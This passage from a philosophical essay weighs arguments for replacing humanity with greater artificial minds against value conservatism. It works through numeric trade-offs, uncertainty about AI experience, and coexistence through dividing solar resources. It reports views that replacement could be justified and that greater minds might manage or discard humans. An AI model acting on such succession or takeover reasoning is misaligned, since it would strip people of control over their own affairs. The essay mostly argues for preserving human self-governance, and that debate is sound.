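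Partiality also stops protecting us once greater minds are in charge. If we may prefer our own kind because it is ours, they may prefer theirs. Cohen's idea of particular value is more useful here because it gives everyone a reason to preserve humanity. Greater minds would have that reason even if they were completely impartial and did not share our affection for humanity, just as we have reason to preserve *David* although it is not one of our kind.

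### How much gain would be enough

Neither Cohen nor Nebel gives a rate of exchange between existing value and new value. In the earlier example, a person's life contained 40 points of excellence and an artificial mind had 2,000. If we multiply the value of existing things by ten, her life counts for 400 points, which is still far less than 2,000. The weight would have to exceed 50 to favour keeping her kind of life over the artificial mind, and it would have to exceed 500 if the mind had 20,000 points. Whatever weight we choose, a large enough gain would overcome it.

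We could avoid this by giving existing value absolute priority, so that no gain ever justified destroying anything valuable, but then it would be wrong to clear an ordinary meadow to build a hospital. Cohen did not hold this view, and nobody else seems to.

His examples are also much better evidence about small gains than about large ones. Quigley describes value conservatism as a view about replacing valuable things with somewhat more valuable ones. Michelangelo's *Eve* is more beautiful than *David*, but only as one masterpiece may be more beautiful than another. Our reaction to that case is little evidence about a thousandfold improvement, which we can hardly imagine. Conservatism is therefore a strong objection to replacing humanity with slightly greater minds, but a much weaker one if the new minds would be vastly greater.

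Uncertainty helps to make up for this. Suppose we multiply existing value by ten, from 40 points to 400, and the artificial mind has 2,000 points if it really understands and feels, but none if it only seems to. Replacement is then worth more on average only if the chance that it really understands and feels is greater than one in five. Without that extra weight, the chance would only need to be greater than one in fifty. Philosophers disagree about whether existing AI systems have beliefs or experiences. Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the Turing Award, told Jacobin that people like Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future". We would lose relatively little by postponing the choice until we knew more about such minds, whereas nobody could undo the replacement.

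Someone who was certain about the artificial minds could not use this argument. She might still say that humanity may decline to bring about the better outcome, just as Parfit allowed that we may sometimes be obliged to choose the worse one. Shiller nearly agrees, since he leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to refuse to be replaced. His remaining disagreement with Frick and Williams is about what would be decent, and he thinks a species that insisted on staying would be selfish. He is right if humanity is only one way of producing good lives, but if it is worth caring about for its own sake, wanting it to continue is no more selfish than wanting a friend to live.

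### Whether coexistence removes the conflict

If the world could have both humanity and greater minds, we would not have to decide how much gain outweighs the loss of humanity. The premise that keeping humanity would mean less excellence assumes that the two compete for the same resources. Shiller has the Earth in mind, where farms and cities already cover much of the land. But the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and artificial minds would not need to live here. Readers of the LessWrong post *There are two moral worldviews* discussed a related division, in which people with ordinary human values get nearby resources and people with more exotic aims get distant ones. One reader asked whether people with ordinary values care about anything outside the solar system.

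Suppose that human beings turn the Earth's sunlight into 1 unit of excellence, and that artificial minds could turn it into 1,000. If the artificial minds used all the rest of the Sun's output, they would have about 2.2 trillion units. Someone who simply adds up excellence would still want to give them the Earth, because 1,000 is more than 1, however small a share of the total that is. The answer changes if each further unit of the same kind of excellence adds less value than the one before, as Hurka thinks it does. If we add the square roots of the human and artificial totals, for example, keeping humanity adds 1, while giving up the Earth reduces the artificial minds' value by only about 0.0003.

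Maximax and averaging would again give different results, but people who argue for replacement most naturally use the simple total, and under that rule the conflict remains even if we keep very little. Justifying the human share requires either diminishing value or some weight for existing things. With the figures above, that weight would have to be greater than 1,000, so the justification depends mostly on diminishing value.

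Frick's view makes coexistence less demanding, since it requires humanity to survive but not to number in the billions. Shiller similarly says that a token number of people would be enough to preserve whatever is valuable in our species. He may be right about the number, but a token community might still fail to preserve humanity. We would not say that All Souls had survived if a museum kept its dining hall and hired actors to eat there. If humanity is a continuing history, its members must be able to argue, govern themselves and begin things whose outcome they do not know, which requires some power as well as some land.

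Faggella's worthy successor would determine the future path of life, possibly including ours. A perfectionist who accepted coexistence might still want greater minds to manage us so that we wasted less of our talent. Dividing resources between humans and greater minds does not settle this dispute. A settlement would have to leave humans in control of their own affairs, even where greater minds would run them better, and it would need a justification other than the amount of excellence it produced.

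Torres doubts that any such settlement would last. Once posthumans ran the world, Torres argues, we would be useless to them and would take up resources they could use better, so it is implausible that they would keep us for long. This assumes that they would keep only what was useful. Cohen gives them a reason to keep us even if we are useless, and people do spend money on protecting giant pandas and old buildings. But people have also exterminated many species they had good reason to preserve. Whether humans survived beside greater minds would depend on what those minds cared about and whether we could still hold them to any agreement.
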